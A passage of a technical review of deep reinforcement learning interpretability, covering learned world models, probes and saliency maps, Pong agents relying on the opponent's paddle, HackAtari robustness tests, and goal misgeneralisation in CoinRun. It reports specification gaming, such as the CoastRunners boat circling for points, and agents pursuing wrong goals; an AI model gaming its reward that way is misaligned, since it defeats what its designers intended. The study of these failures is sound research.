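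Its successor, EfficientZero V2, came out in 2024, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed it as the best agent on the benchmark. Other work tries to make the search faster. MuZero has to compute each latent state from the one before it, while *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to expand parts of the tree in parallel.

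### Dreamer: learning from imagined play

The Dreamer agents use their learned model only for training. The technical overview *Reinforcement Learning* traces them to PlaNet, an earlier agent that used its model to plan each action. DreamerV2 brought the approach to Atari. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, and the work appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

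DreamerV3 starts from a situation in its replay memory and uses its model to simulate what would follow. A policy network, called the actor, chooses the actions, and the model predicts the next latent states and rewards. After 16 steps, or about one second of Atari play at four frames per decision, a value network called the critic estimates the reward still to come. The algorithm then raises the probability of actions that led to higher returns than the critic predicted. In the real game, the agent samples actions from the actor without searching.

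This method depends even more on the model during training, because the actor learns entirely from imagined play. If the model predicts a reward that the real game would not give, the actor may learn to pursue it. The agent keeps collecting real experience, which can correct such errors in the model.

Unlike MuZero's model, Dreamer's also has to reconstruct the screen from its latent state, so Hafner and colleagues could turn its predictions into video. Given five images of a maze or a four-legged robot and the actions that followed, the model produced the next 45 frames without any more real images. People can use such videos to check what the model predicts, but not to tell which of the visible details the actor uses.

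DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a graded series of easier tasks. Collecting diamonds requires a long chain of steps with few rewards. These results show that an agent can benefit from a model without searching when it acts, consistent with Hamrick and colleagues' findings on MuZero.

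Reconstructing every detail uses model capacity on things that may not matter to the task. *MuDreamer* (2024) therefore removes the reconstruction requirement from DreamerV3. This brings Dreamer closer to MuZero, but it also removes the built-in way to turn the model's predictions into pictures.

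## What the learned models of MuZero, IRIS and DIAMOND represent

Unlike DreamerV3, MuZero has no built-in way to turn its latent states into images. To find out what those states contain, Guei and colleagues added a decoder network to do this and trained it together with MuZero's own three networks. They trained a separate agent for each of five games: Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku (where five stones in a row win), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong.

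### MuZero with a decoder

The decoder adds a loss term that penalises differences between the decoded image and the real screen, at the current step and at each of the five predicted steps. This term also trains the representation and dynamics networks, which pushes them to keep visual detail that plain MuZero could discard. The Atari agents also had a consistency loss like EfficientZero's.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
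|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pac-Man (score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

A lead of 89 Elo points means winning about 62% of games. The decoder evidently did little harm to play, and the differences may be luck, since there was only one agent per game and setting. But even the Atari agents without a decoder kept the consistency loss, so they were not plain MuZero agents. An ordinary MuZero agent's latent states may therefore contain less order than the decoded images show.

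On positions like those the agents met late in training, the decoder put the stones in the right places, but ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man were blurred. In Breakout the ball was missing, even when the decoder worked from the current screen with no imagined steps. Yet this agent averaged 359 points, and it could hardly have done so without responding to the ball. The fault is therefore more likely in the decoder than in the learned model, since the ball covers only a few of the image's 9,216 pixels and leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error.

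A test of different loss settings in Breakout supports this reading. The decoded images were mostly wrong when the decoder's loss had a low weight, and much clearer when it had a high weight and the consistency loss was used. The agent's scores stayed between 331 and 384 across all settings, with no clear trend. Image clarity is therefore a poor guide to how well the agent plays, and an object missing from the image may still be represented in the latent state.

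In the Atari games, images decoded from the predicted states stayed close to the real screens for the five steps used in training, about a third of a second of play. They then deteriorated, with paddles, ghosts and score digits becoming blurred. Predictions in Go and Gomoku followed the real game for much longer, although some stones were blurred after 20 moves.

Guei and colleagues also decoded a whole search tree in Gomoku. The decoded images were clear for legal positions but blurred after impossible moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and after moves beyond the end of the game. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still correctly favoured Black. Over 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end, which shows that the latent state still carried the outcome when the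 decoded image no longer made sense.

### Encoded and predicted states drift apart

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The model's latent state had just four numbers, which made it small enough to plot. They traced one successful run through the latent space twice, once by encoding every real observation with the representation network, and once by encoding only the first observation and letting the dynamics network predict the later latent states. The two paths should have coincided, but the predicted one ran through a completely different region, and the same thing happened in repeated experiments.

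The predictions were still useful despite this mismatch. In a "blindfold" test, the agents saw the true state only at set intervals and relied on predicted latent states in between. All of them still solved the task when they saw the true state every ten steps. The prediction network had apparently learned to handle latent states from both regions. A probe or decoder fitted only to encoded states could still misinterpret predicted ones. Guei and colleagues avoided this problem by training their decoder on both.

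De Vries and colleagues then added a consistency loss. The paths moved closer together and the agents learned MountainCar faster, but the loss did not help in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and gets frequent rewards. One agent trained with the loss still solved MountainCar with as many as 200 steps between observations, but each setting was run only once.

### Why MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model

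A latent state can look odd and still yield the right rewards, so it makes sense to test the rewards directly. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, compared the discounted rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of $h$ actions, $\hat r$, with those the real environment gave, $r$:

$$\text{error} = \left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

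The researchers trained 20 agents on Breakout and 30 each on CartPole and Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. When the agents followed their own policies, the model's error was close to zero over short action sequences and grew with length. The researchers then tested every possible sequence of four actions in Breakout and Lunar Lander, and of eight in CartPole. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later, and a deeper search won't find a better policy if the model's estimate of it is wrong.

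He and colleagues then removed the policy network's guidance from the search and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the outcome would depend on the model. The unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Breakout, removing the guidance hurt a search with the real simulator at least as much, so the learned model was not the only cause of the failure there. With guidance, searching the learned model in Lunar Lander improved on the policy network, but by much less than searching the real simulator did. In Breakout, guided search with the learned model never did better than the policy network alone.

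He and colleagues conclude that the policy network also protects the search by keeping it where the model is accurate. Guei and colleagues propose another reason why errors do limited damage. The search averages many value estimates, and if each consists of the true value $\mu$ plus an error $\delta_i$, the average of $n$ estimates is

$$\bar X = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

Averaging predictions cancels errors that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 predicted positions were much more accurate than single predictions. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within bounds. These measurements followed moves from recorded games, where the results of He and colleagues suggest the model is most accurate. They don't show that errors cancel on branches the agent would rarely take.

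Search can compensate for the model's errors only up to a point. Searching beyond 400 simulations per move improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell when the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because the errors accumulated.

### IRIS and DIAMOND: models that predict images

Some agents learn from models that produce images directly, so nobody has to add a decoder afterwards. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced one such agent, IRIS. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, turns each frame into a short list of tokens, which are entries from a learned vocabulary. A transformer reads the past tokens and actions and predicts the tokens of the next frame one at a time, along with the reward and whether the game ends. The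 policy learns only from these predicted frames, and the agent plays the real game only to collect data for the model.

The predictions can be very accurate. In one Pong example, the model was given two real frames and the actions that followed, and it reproduced the rest of the sequence exactly, including the change on the scoreboard. In Breakout, it predicted a reward when the ball broke a brick and the end of the episode when the player missed the ball.

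DIAMOND, which Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, introduced, uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, the algorithm adds noise to the real next frame and trains the network $D$ to recover the clean one from the noisy version, the earlier frames and the actions:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\big\lVert D(x^{\tau}_{t+1}, \tau, x_{\le t}, a_{\le t}) - x_{t+1}\big\rVert^2\right]$$

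Here $x_{t+1}$ is the real next frame, $x^{\tau}_{t+1}$ the noisy version, $\tau$ the noise level, and $x_{\le t}$ and $a_{\le t}$ the earlier frames and actions. To imagine a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in three steps. With one step, it produced a blurred opponent in Boxing, an average of the places he might move to. Three steps gave a sharp figure in one place. The sharp image is better for training, but it doesn't show a viewer that the opponent could have gone elsewhere.

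Alonso and colleagues trained IRIS and DIAMOND on the same recordings of expert play and compared the successive frames each generated. In IRIS's version of Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy and into a reward again. Bricks and score digits in its version of Breakout also changed for no reason. DIAMOND's frames had none of these faults, and its Breakout score rose by the correct 7 points when a red brick broke. After two hours of play per game, the DIAMOND agent averaged 3,699 points in Asterix and 133 in Breakout, compared with 854 and 84 for IRIS. But IRIS did far better in some other games, such as Demon Attack (2,034 to 288), so consistent images do not guarantee a better agent.

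### What probes find inside the two models

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, fitted linear probes to the internal activations of both models, using 10,000 frames per game and true positions from the console's memory. The results are R² values on frames held back from fitting. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that. For Breakout, the best layer of each model gave:

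| Linear probe on | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

A probe can read the paddle and score straight from the pixels, so the near-perfect figures for them are almost no evidence of what the models represent. Only the ball result is informative, because a simple probe could read the ball's position at least roughly from both models, while the probe on raw pixels failed to find it. In Pong, which has no bricks to complicate the task, the best linear R² for the ball was 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND, but the published controls cover only Breakout.

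A probe trained on shuffled labels has nothing to learn and should score about 0, so a score of −0.5 suggests that the probes were fitting noise. The risk is greatest for raw pixels, because a 64 by 64 colour image holds 12,288 numbers and each probe had only 8,000 training frames. A better-regularised probe might also find the ball in the pixels, which would narrow the gap.

In IRIS, a probe on the autoencoder alone scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and a probe on the transformer, which does the predicting, scored only slightly higher, at 0.85. The probes therefore show mainly that IRIS compresses the current frame well. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the same position scored −0.27 while a small neural network scored 0.91, so the information can be present even when a linear probe fails to find it.

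To test whether IRIS uses these representations, Zhang shifted the activations $h$ in one layer along the direction $\hat w$ that the probe had found:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w$$

The predicted tokens changed more as the shift $\alpha$ grew, with a correlation of 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes from this that the model uses the directions, but reports no comparison with random directions. Pushing a network's activations further in almost any direction it responds to will change its output more, and for small shifts the change typically grows with the square of $\alpha$. Evenly spaced numbers starting at zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares, so an arbitrary direction could produce the reported figure.

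The effect for the ball was also small, about a sixteenth of that for the paddle at the largest shift reported, and the test measured only how much the predictions changed. If the direction encodes the ball's horizontal position, a shift along it should move the ball sideways in the imagined frames and leave everything else unchanged. Random shifts of equal length should not have this effect. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring that a change to the hidden state start and sustain an alternative imagined future.

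### What an overseer can learn from predicted futures

The policies of IRIS and DIAMOND learn from the frames their world models generate. An overseer who sees enemies flicker into rewards in generated frames of Asterix has found a fault in the agent's training and can correct it before the agent is used. Images decoded from MuZero's latent states are less direct evidence of such faults, because its search uses only the latent states.

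DIAMOND predicts rewards with a separate network, so the predicted reward can be wrong even when the video is perfect. Once trained, the policies of IRIS and DIAMOND choose actions without consulting the world model, so its video can show where an action might lead but not why the policy chose it.

Rare events are harder still to model. To leave the first level of Frostbite, the player has to build an igloo and then get back to it. The IRIS agent seldom managed this, so its model could not properly simulate the later levels. Alonso and colleagues also trained their diffusion model on 87 hours of human play in the shooting game Counter-Strike. Because the recordings rarely showed anyone trying to jump again in mid-air and failing, the model let players do it, and a viewer who didn't know the rules would have had no reason to doubt the result.

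*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) shows that a model can also represent the present correctly and still get the effects of actions wrong. In a simulated running task, a probe could read the runner's current speed from three copies of a video-prediction model with an R² of about 0.6. Vakalis then made the same brief changes to the actions in the simulator and in the model, and compared the effects on speed five steps later. The model's R² for these effects was between −6.3 and −3.4, far worse than predicting no effect. Another type of model made much smaller errors on the same task, so the extreme result does not apply to all world models.

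Vakalis found that disagreement among several models ranked errors well only near the training data, which limits its use as a warning. The overseer's most important questions are about unusual actions, for which the predictions are least reliable. In an Atari game, the overseer can check a prediction by saving the state, carrying out the actions and comparing the result, but doing this with a physical machine means taking the risk that the prediction was supposed to assess.

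## Pong: agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball

The opponent in Atari's Pong is a simple program that keeps its paddle level with the ball. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and many trained agents seem to do so. They win easily in the normal game but lose badly when the opponent stops tracking the ball. Researchers had examined Pong agents with saliency maps for years without noticing this reliance on the opponent's paddle.

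### Blurring the screen to make a saliency map

Saliency maps based on slight changes to single pixels were hard to read, partly because the changes that most affect a network often don't resemble anything that could happen in the game. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) instead blurred one small region of the screen at a time. Blurring the ball makes its position less certain without adding a new object.

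For a frame $I$ and a position $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}$$

Here $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and $M_{ij}$ is a mask that is strongest at the chosen position and fades to 0 around it. The result is blurred near that position and sharp elsewhere. The saliency of the position is

$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2$$

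where $\pi$ is the list of scores that the network gives to the actions before it turns them into probabilities. If a blur changes the scores for "up" and "down" from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1, the saliency is ½(1² + 1²) = 1. The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for an 80 by 80 image. They made a second map in the same way for the network's value estimate.

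Greydanus and colleagues trained their agents with A3C, an algorithm that trains one network to output both a policy and a value. The network saw one frame at a time and kept earlier information in an LSTM. The Pong agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

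The researchers changed their minds after seeing the saliency map. While the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the winning shot, it highlighted only the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked because the ball and the opponent moved predictably, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

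The map is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers blurred only the current frame, so the LSTM could still hold the ball's position and speed from earlier frames. An agent that depended heavily on the ball could therefore barely react to one blurred image of it. To settle the question, researchers would have to change how the ball or the opponent moved and see whether the shot still worked.

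### Planted hints and untested claims

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their maps could expose a shortcut they had planted. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed a strong expert agent's most probable action, then trained new agents to predict the expert's action. They trained control agents the same way, but with random hint pixels. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The maps showed a clear difference in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

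The maps also helped people without training in the field. The researchers showed 31 students videos of both kinds of agent playing Breakout. Without maps, 11 students said the control agent had the more robust strategy. With maps, 18 did, although 8 still chose the agent that used the hints.

Hint pixels are an easy case because a sound strategy has no use for them, so any sensitivity to them is suspicious. A map helps much less when the shortcut involves an object that a good player would also watch.

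Many researchers have nevertheless drawn conclusions from maps alone. In 2020, Atrey and colleagues tested such conclusions by changing the game and found many unsupported. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) reports that Atrey's team also found experimental verification for only 7% of the claims they reviewed.

### The opponent's paddle as a substitute for the ball

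Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues revealed the Pong shortcut in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). They trained agents with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, in small steps, towards actions that turned out better than expected. After 20 million frames, the agents averaged 16.4 in Pong, where the best possible result is 21. Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope.

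The researchers then made the opponent invisible. It played as before, but the agents' scores fell to the level of random play, which averages −20.7. DQN agents' scores fell similarly. The maps had correctly shown that the opponent's paddle mattered to these agents, but not how they used it. A player might watch the opponent to aim away from it or to locate the ball.

To test how well the opponent's paddle can stand in for the ball, Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996, so a straight-line prediction from the paddle's height accounts for about 99% of the variation in the ball's. The ball also flickers on screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide. The correlation is probably somewhat lower against a strong agent, since the opponent loses points only when it fails to reach the ball.

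Hiding the opponent is a crude test. The opponent was visible throughout training, so the agents may have failed simply because the screen looked strange. A second version of the game, "lazy enemy", avoids most of this problem by keeping the opponent visible. After returning the ball, the opponent stands still until the agent hits the ball back. This should hardly affect an agent that tracks the ball, but one that tracks the opponent's paddle will be in the wrong place.

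Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained for 200 million frames, and people with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, on both versions:

| Player | Normal Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Four of the five algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. The exception was IMPALA, which trains a deeper network on experience from many copies of the game at once. It played the normal game worse than DQN but kept most of its score.

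These methods can learn the altered game. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents for 10 million frames on normal Pong. Their average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent turned lazy, while PPO agents trained on the lazy version scored 18.1 there. The first group's play evidently depended on the opponent's usual movements.

Delfosse and colleagues call the fault "goal misalignment". In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, whereas these agents could no longer return the ball.

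### SCoBots: objects, relations and a decision tree

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut because they were building an agent whose decisions people can read, called a SCoBot (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent). The agent first turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as type, position and size. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between the player's paddle and the ball. Finally, a decision tree chooses an action by comparing these numbers with thresholds.

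The researchers first use PPO to train a small neural network on the relations, then fit a tree that imitates it. The tree chooses the actions when the agent plays, so the path through it is the actual reason for each action. In one moment of Skiing, for example, the SCoBot steered right because the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

In Pong, the path showed that the tree was choosing its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. This odd result led the researchers to look at how the opponent moved, and then to test ordinary deep agents with the opponent hidden.

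A readable agent is also easier to correct. A user could delete one relation, the vertical distance between the two paddles, and retrain the agent. Delfosse and colleagues went further and removed the opponent from the list of objects. The retrained SCoBot averaged 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Hiding the opponent cannot affect an agent that never receives it as input, so the unchanged score in the normal game is more informative. It shows that an agent can play Pong well without seeing its opponent.

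The researchers also tried a gentler correction. They left the opponent in place and added a reward based on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. These agents did not learn to rely on the opponent either.

Across nine games, SCoBots scored about as well as deep agents trained for the same 20 million frames. But they never had to find anything in an image, because a tool called OCAtari read the objects and their positions from the console's memory. People had also already decided which objects exist and which relations might matter. When the researchers removed 5% of the objects and added random position errors of about 3 pixels, agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. However, that test used the neural-network version, so it is weak evidence of how the decision trees would perform with the same errors.

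A list of objects also leaves things out. In Ms. Pac-Man the player must navigate a maze, and Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their current concepts do not cover this. A robot with a camera cannot read objects from console memory, so its object extractor would be another trained network with its own errors.

### HackAtari: the same test in other games

Pong might have been a special case, so Blüml and colleagues looked for similar failures in other Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so the team's software, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The researchers tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 episodes of each.

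To check that the changes did not make the games harder for people, the researchers recruited participants online for 15 games, with one variation of each. Every participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. The paper reports 134 participants in one passage and 128 elsewhere. According to the appendix, 160 people finished, and the researchers reached 128 by excluding those who had skipped a phase, stopped playing or had technical trouble. That left only eight or nine people per game.

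These are some of the average scores before and after the change:

| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
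| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player has to get a chicken across a road. With the cars stopped, walking straight ahead is enough, but DQN never got across.

To compare players whose scores differ so much, Blüml and colleagues measured each one's relative change. Let $M$ be a player's score and $R$ the score of random play in the original game, and $M'$ and $R'$ the same scores in the variation:

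$$\text{change} = \frac{(M'-R') - (M-R)}{|M-R|}$$

For lazy-enemy Pong, this gives −86% for DQN, −10% for IMPALA and about +55% for people. People lost badly in both versions, and their 3-point gain looks large as a percentage only because they had started so close to random play.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. One of those was Bowling, where it had scored below random play even in the original game, so the drop there means little. Averaged over all the variations, IMPALA still scored above the human reference.

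It is not clear why IMPALA held up better. Blüml and colleagues credit its architecture in one passage and features of its training algorithm in another. They write in the main text that every deep agent except IMPALA used DQN's smaller network, but in the appendix that their PPO agents used an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain the difference, since PPO's scores collapsed in most of the same games.

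SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. This is partly because they receive object positions from the console's memory, so changing an object's colour cannot confuse them. When a change affected gameplay, agents with object-based inputs usually lost a lot too.

Agents can avoid the Pong shortcut without a decision tree. Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents that saw images with everything except the objects masked out. These agents could still see the opponent, but two versions averaged about 12 against the lazy opponent, compared with −15 for ordinary PPO.

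### Whether a lower score proves a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues conclude from these drops that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts. However, a network may fail on an unfamiliar screen even if it had been using the right cues. The researchers accept this objection for earlier tests that made games harder, where a drop might only show that an agent adapts badly. They argue that added difficulty can't explain the drops on their new variations, because people keep or improve their scores on them.

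The human results make it unlikely that the agents did worse because the variations were harder, at least in most of the games. They are less useful for comparing how well people and agents adapt. The participants always played the original game first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the variation, and they could keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. People also know from everyday life that a stopped car is safe to walk past.

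Even when people find a game easy, an agent can fail at it for some reason other than a shortcut. In Breakout, DQN did slightly better when all the bricks turned red (144 points instead of 123), but its performance collapsed when the paddle and ball turned red. The network may well have relied on the ball but failed to recognise it in a new colour. That is a serious weakness, but a different one from relying on the wrong object.

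Other failures occur because an agent learned the behavior that earned reward, and a change to the game then removed its source of points. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. An agent that has learned to punch monkeys has nothing to do once they are gone. An agent that earns its Seaquest points by shooting enemies will also score nothing once the enemies are gone if it has never learned to rescue divers.

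Removing enemies can even make a game harder to learn. In the 2024 *HackAtari* experiments of Delfosse and colleagues, PPO agents trained directly on Kangaroo without its dangers scored 0, as did agents trained on Donkey Kong without its barrels. These versions are simpler only for a player who already understands the aim. The agents have to complete a long climb before they earn any reward, the same obstacle that stopped DQN in Montezuma's Revenge.

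Lazy-enemy Pong is better evidence than any of these. The paddles, ball and rewards are the same as before, and the change breaks only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball, which the agent could have exploited. The decision tree had also revealed the same reliance in a SCoBot. The deep networks may still have failed because the combination of positions was unusual. Scores alone can't show whether an agent is using the opponent's paddle to find the ball, but researchers could check by moving that paddle a fixed distance in the middle of a rally. If the agent is relying on it, its own paddle should move in the same direction by a similar amount.

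### Measuring attention throughout training

Beylier and colleagues have tried to make saliency maps more reliable by turning them into numbers and pairing them with behavioural tests. Their main mapping method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until every pixel has a share. They add up the shares of the pixels belonging to an object, such as the ball, and average the totals over 50 images.

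They calculate this profile repeatedly during training, always on the same images, so any change must come from the network's weights. This addresses a common complaint that saliency maps may simply pick out edges or large objects regardless of what the network has learned. The researchers also repeat their main results with other mapping methods, because different methods can produce different maps of the same network.

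They compared four algorithms, including DQN and PPO, on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, and found that each distributed its attention differently. In Breakout, they changed the colours of the bricks and the score display to test whether these differences correlated with robustness. They also varied the reward in a custom version of Pong, and studied a simulated human body that learned to use both vision and a sense of its own posture. The attention profiles helped them identify unintended strategies that the reward had encouraged, and agents that relied too much on redundant senses.

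Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that a profile can't establish whether the policy uses a feature, so they add behavioural tests. In Pong, a profile could show that an agent's sensitivity to the opponent's paddle grew during training, which might lead a researcher to test the agent with that paddle frozen. But the profile covers only objects listed and labelled in advance, so it could still miss a cue that nobody suspected.

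## CoinRun and maze agents: competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The Pong agents could no longer return the ball once the opponent changed its behavior. An agent can also fail by using intact skills to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate this failure experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one agent to run through obstacle courses to a coin at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the course.

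These agents learn from screen images, as DQN does, but they use PPO, a policy-gradient method, instead of Q-learning. Like DreamerV3, PPO uses a critic's estimates of the return to judge actions. Agents trained with Q-learning can probably also learn to pursue the wrong goal competently, because both methods learn about the task only through its rewards. If two goals earn the same reward at every moment of training, DQN's targets cannot distinguish them any better than PPO's updates can. The two algorithms might still learn different goals, and none of the experiments below used DQN.

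### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) uses the case to show that shaping rewards, which engineers add for steps toward a goal to make a task easier to learn, can change which policy is best.

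In CoastRunners, the engineers chose a reward that did not match the race they had in mind, and the agent maximised it. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the agent has learned to pursue something else that was correlated with it in training. The score distinguishes the two faults. The circling boat scored highly, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly in the new situation on the same reward that trained it.

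They also call for different remedies. An engineer who watches the boat in training can see that something is wrong and change the reward. OpenAI also suggests learning from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the race. Neither remedy helps if the coin is always at the end of the course, because the agent behaves in training as the engineer wanted, and a human demonstrator who goes for the coin also runs to the end.

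### Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, the only reward in the game, and collecting it ends the level. Levels are generated at random, so an agent trained on enough of them cannot rely on memorised routes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin.

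Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000, greatly reduced the failure, and more random levels reduced it further. Even agents trained without any such levels missed the coin less often than a player who couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence on them.

The same thing happened in a maze where the agent, a mouse, had to find a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

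In another maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position was not a cue. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a mistake depends on which goal the engineer intended, since the training reward fits "yellow things" and "lines" equally well.

In the last game, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. On new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

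### Why the training reward cannot tell the goals apart

In simplified form, a policy-gradient method changes the network's weights in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat A_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took, and $\hat A_t$ measures how much better that action turned out than the critic expected. The task enters the formula only through $\hat A_t$, which the algorithm calculates from the rewards.

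If the coin is always at the end of the level, a reward of 10 points for touching the coin and a reward of 10 points for reaching the end would arrive at the same moment in every episode. Two training runs with the same random numbers, one using each reward, would therefore make the same updates and produce identical networks, no matter how long both continued on these levels.

The goal the agent learns then depends on which goal is easier to learn with its network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. "Move right" is plausibly simpler than "find the coin", and an agent meets keys more often than it opens chests.

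When the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels, the two rewards differ, but the average score barely reflects the difference. An agent that ignored the coin but always reached the end of the level would average at least 9.8 of the 10 possible points per level, and an engineer could easily attribute the missing 0.2 to ordinary accidents. Those few levels are enough to change what the agent learns, but the engineer has to score them separately to see whether the random placement has worked.

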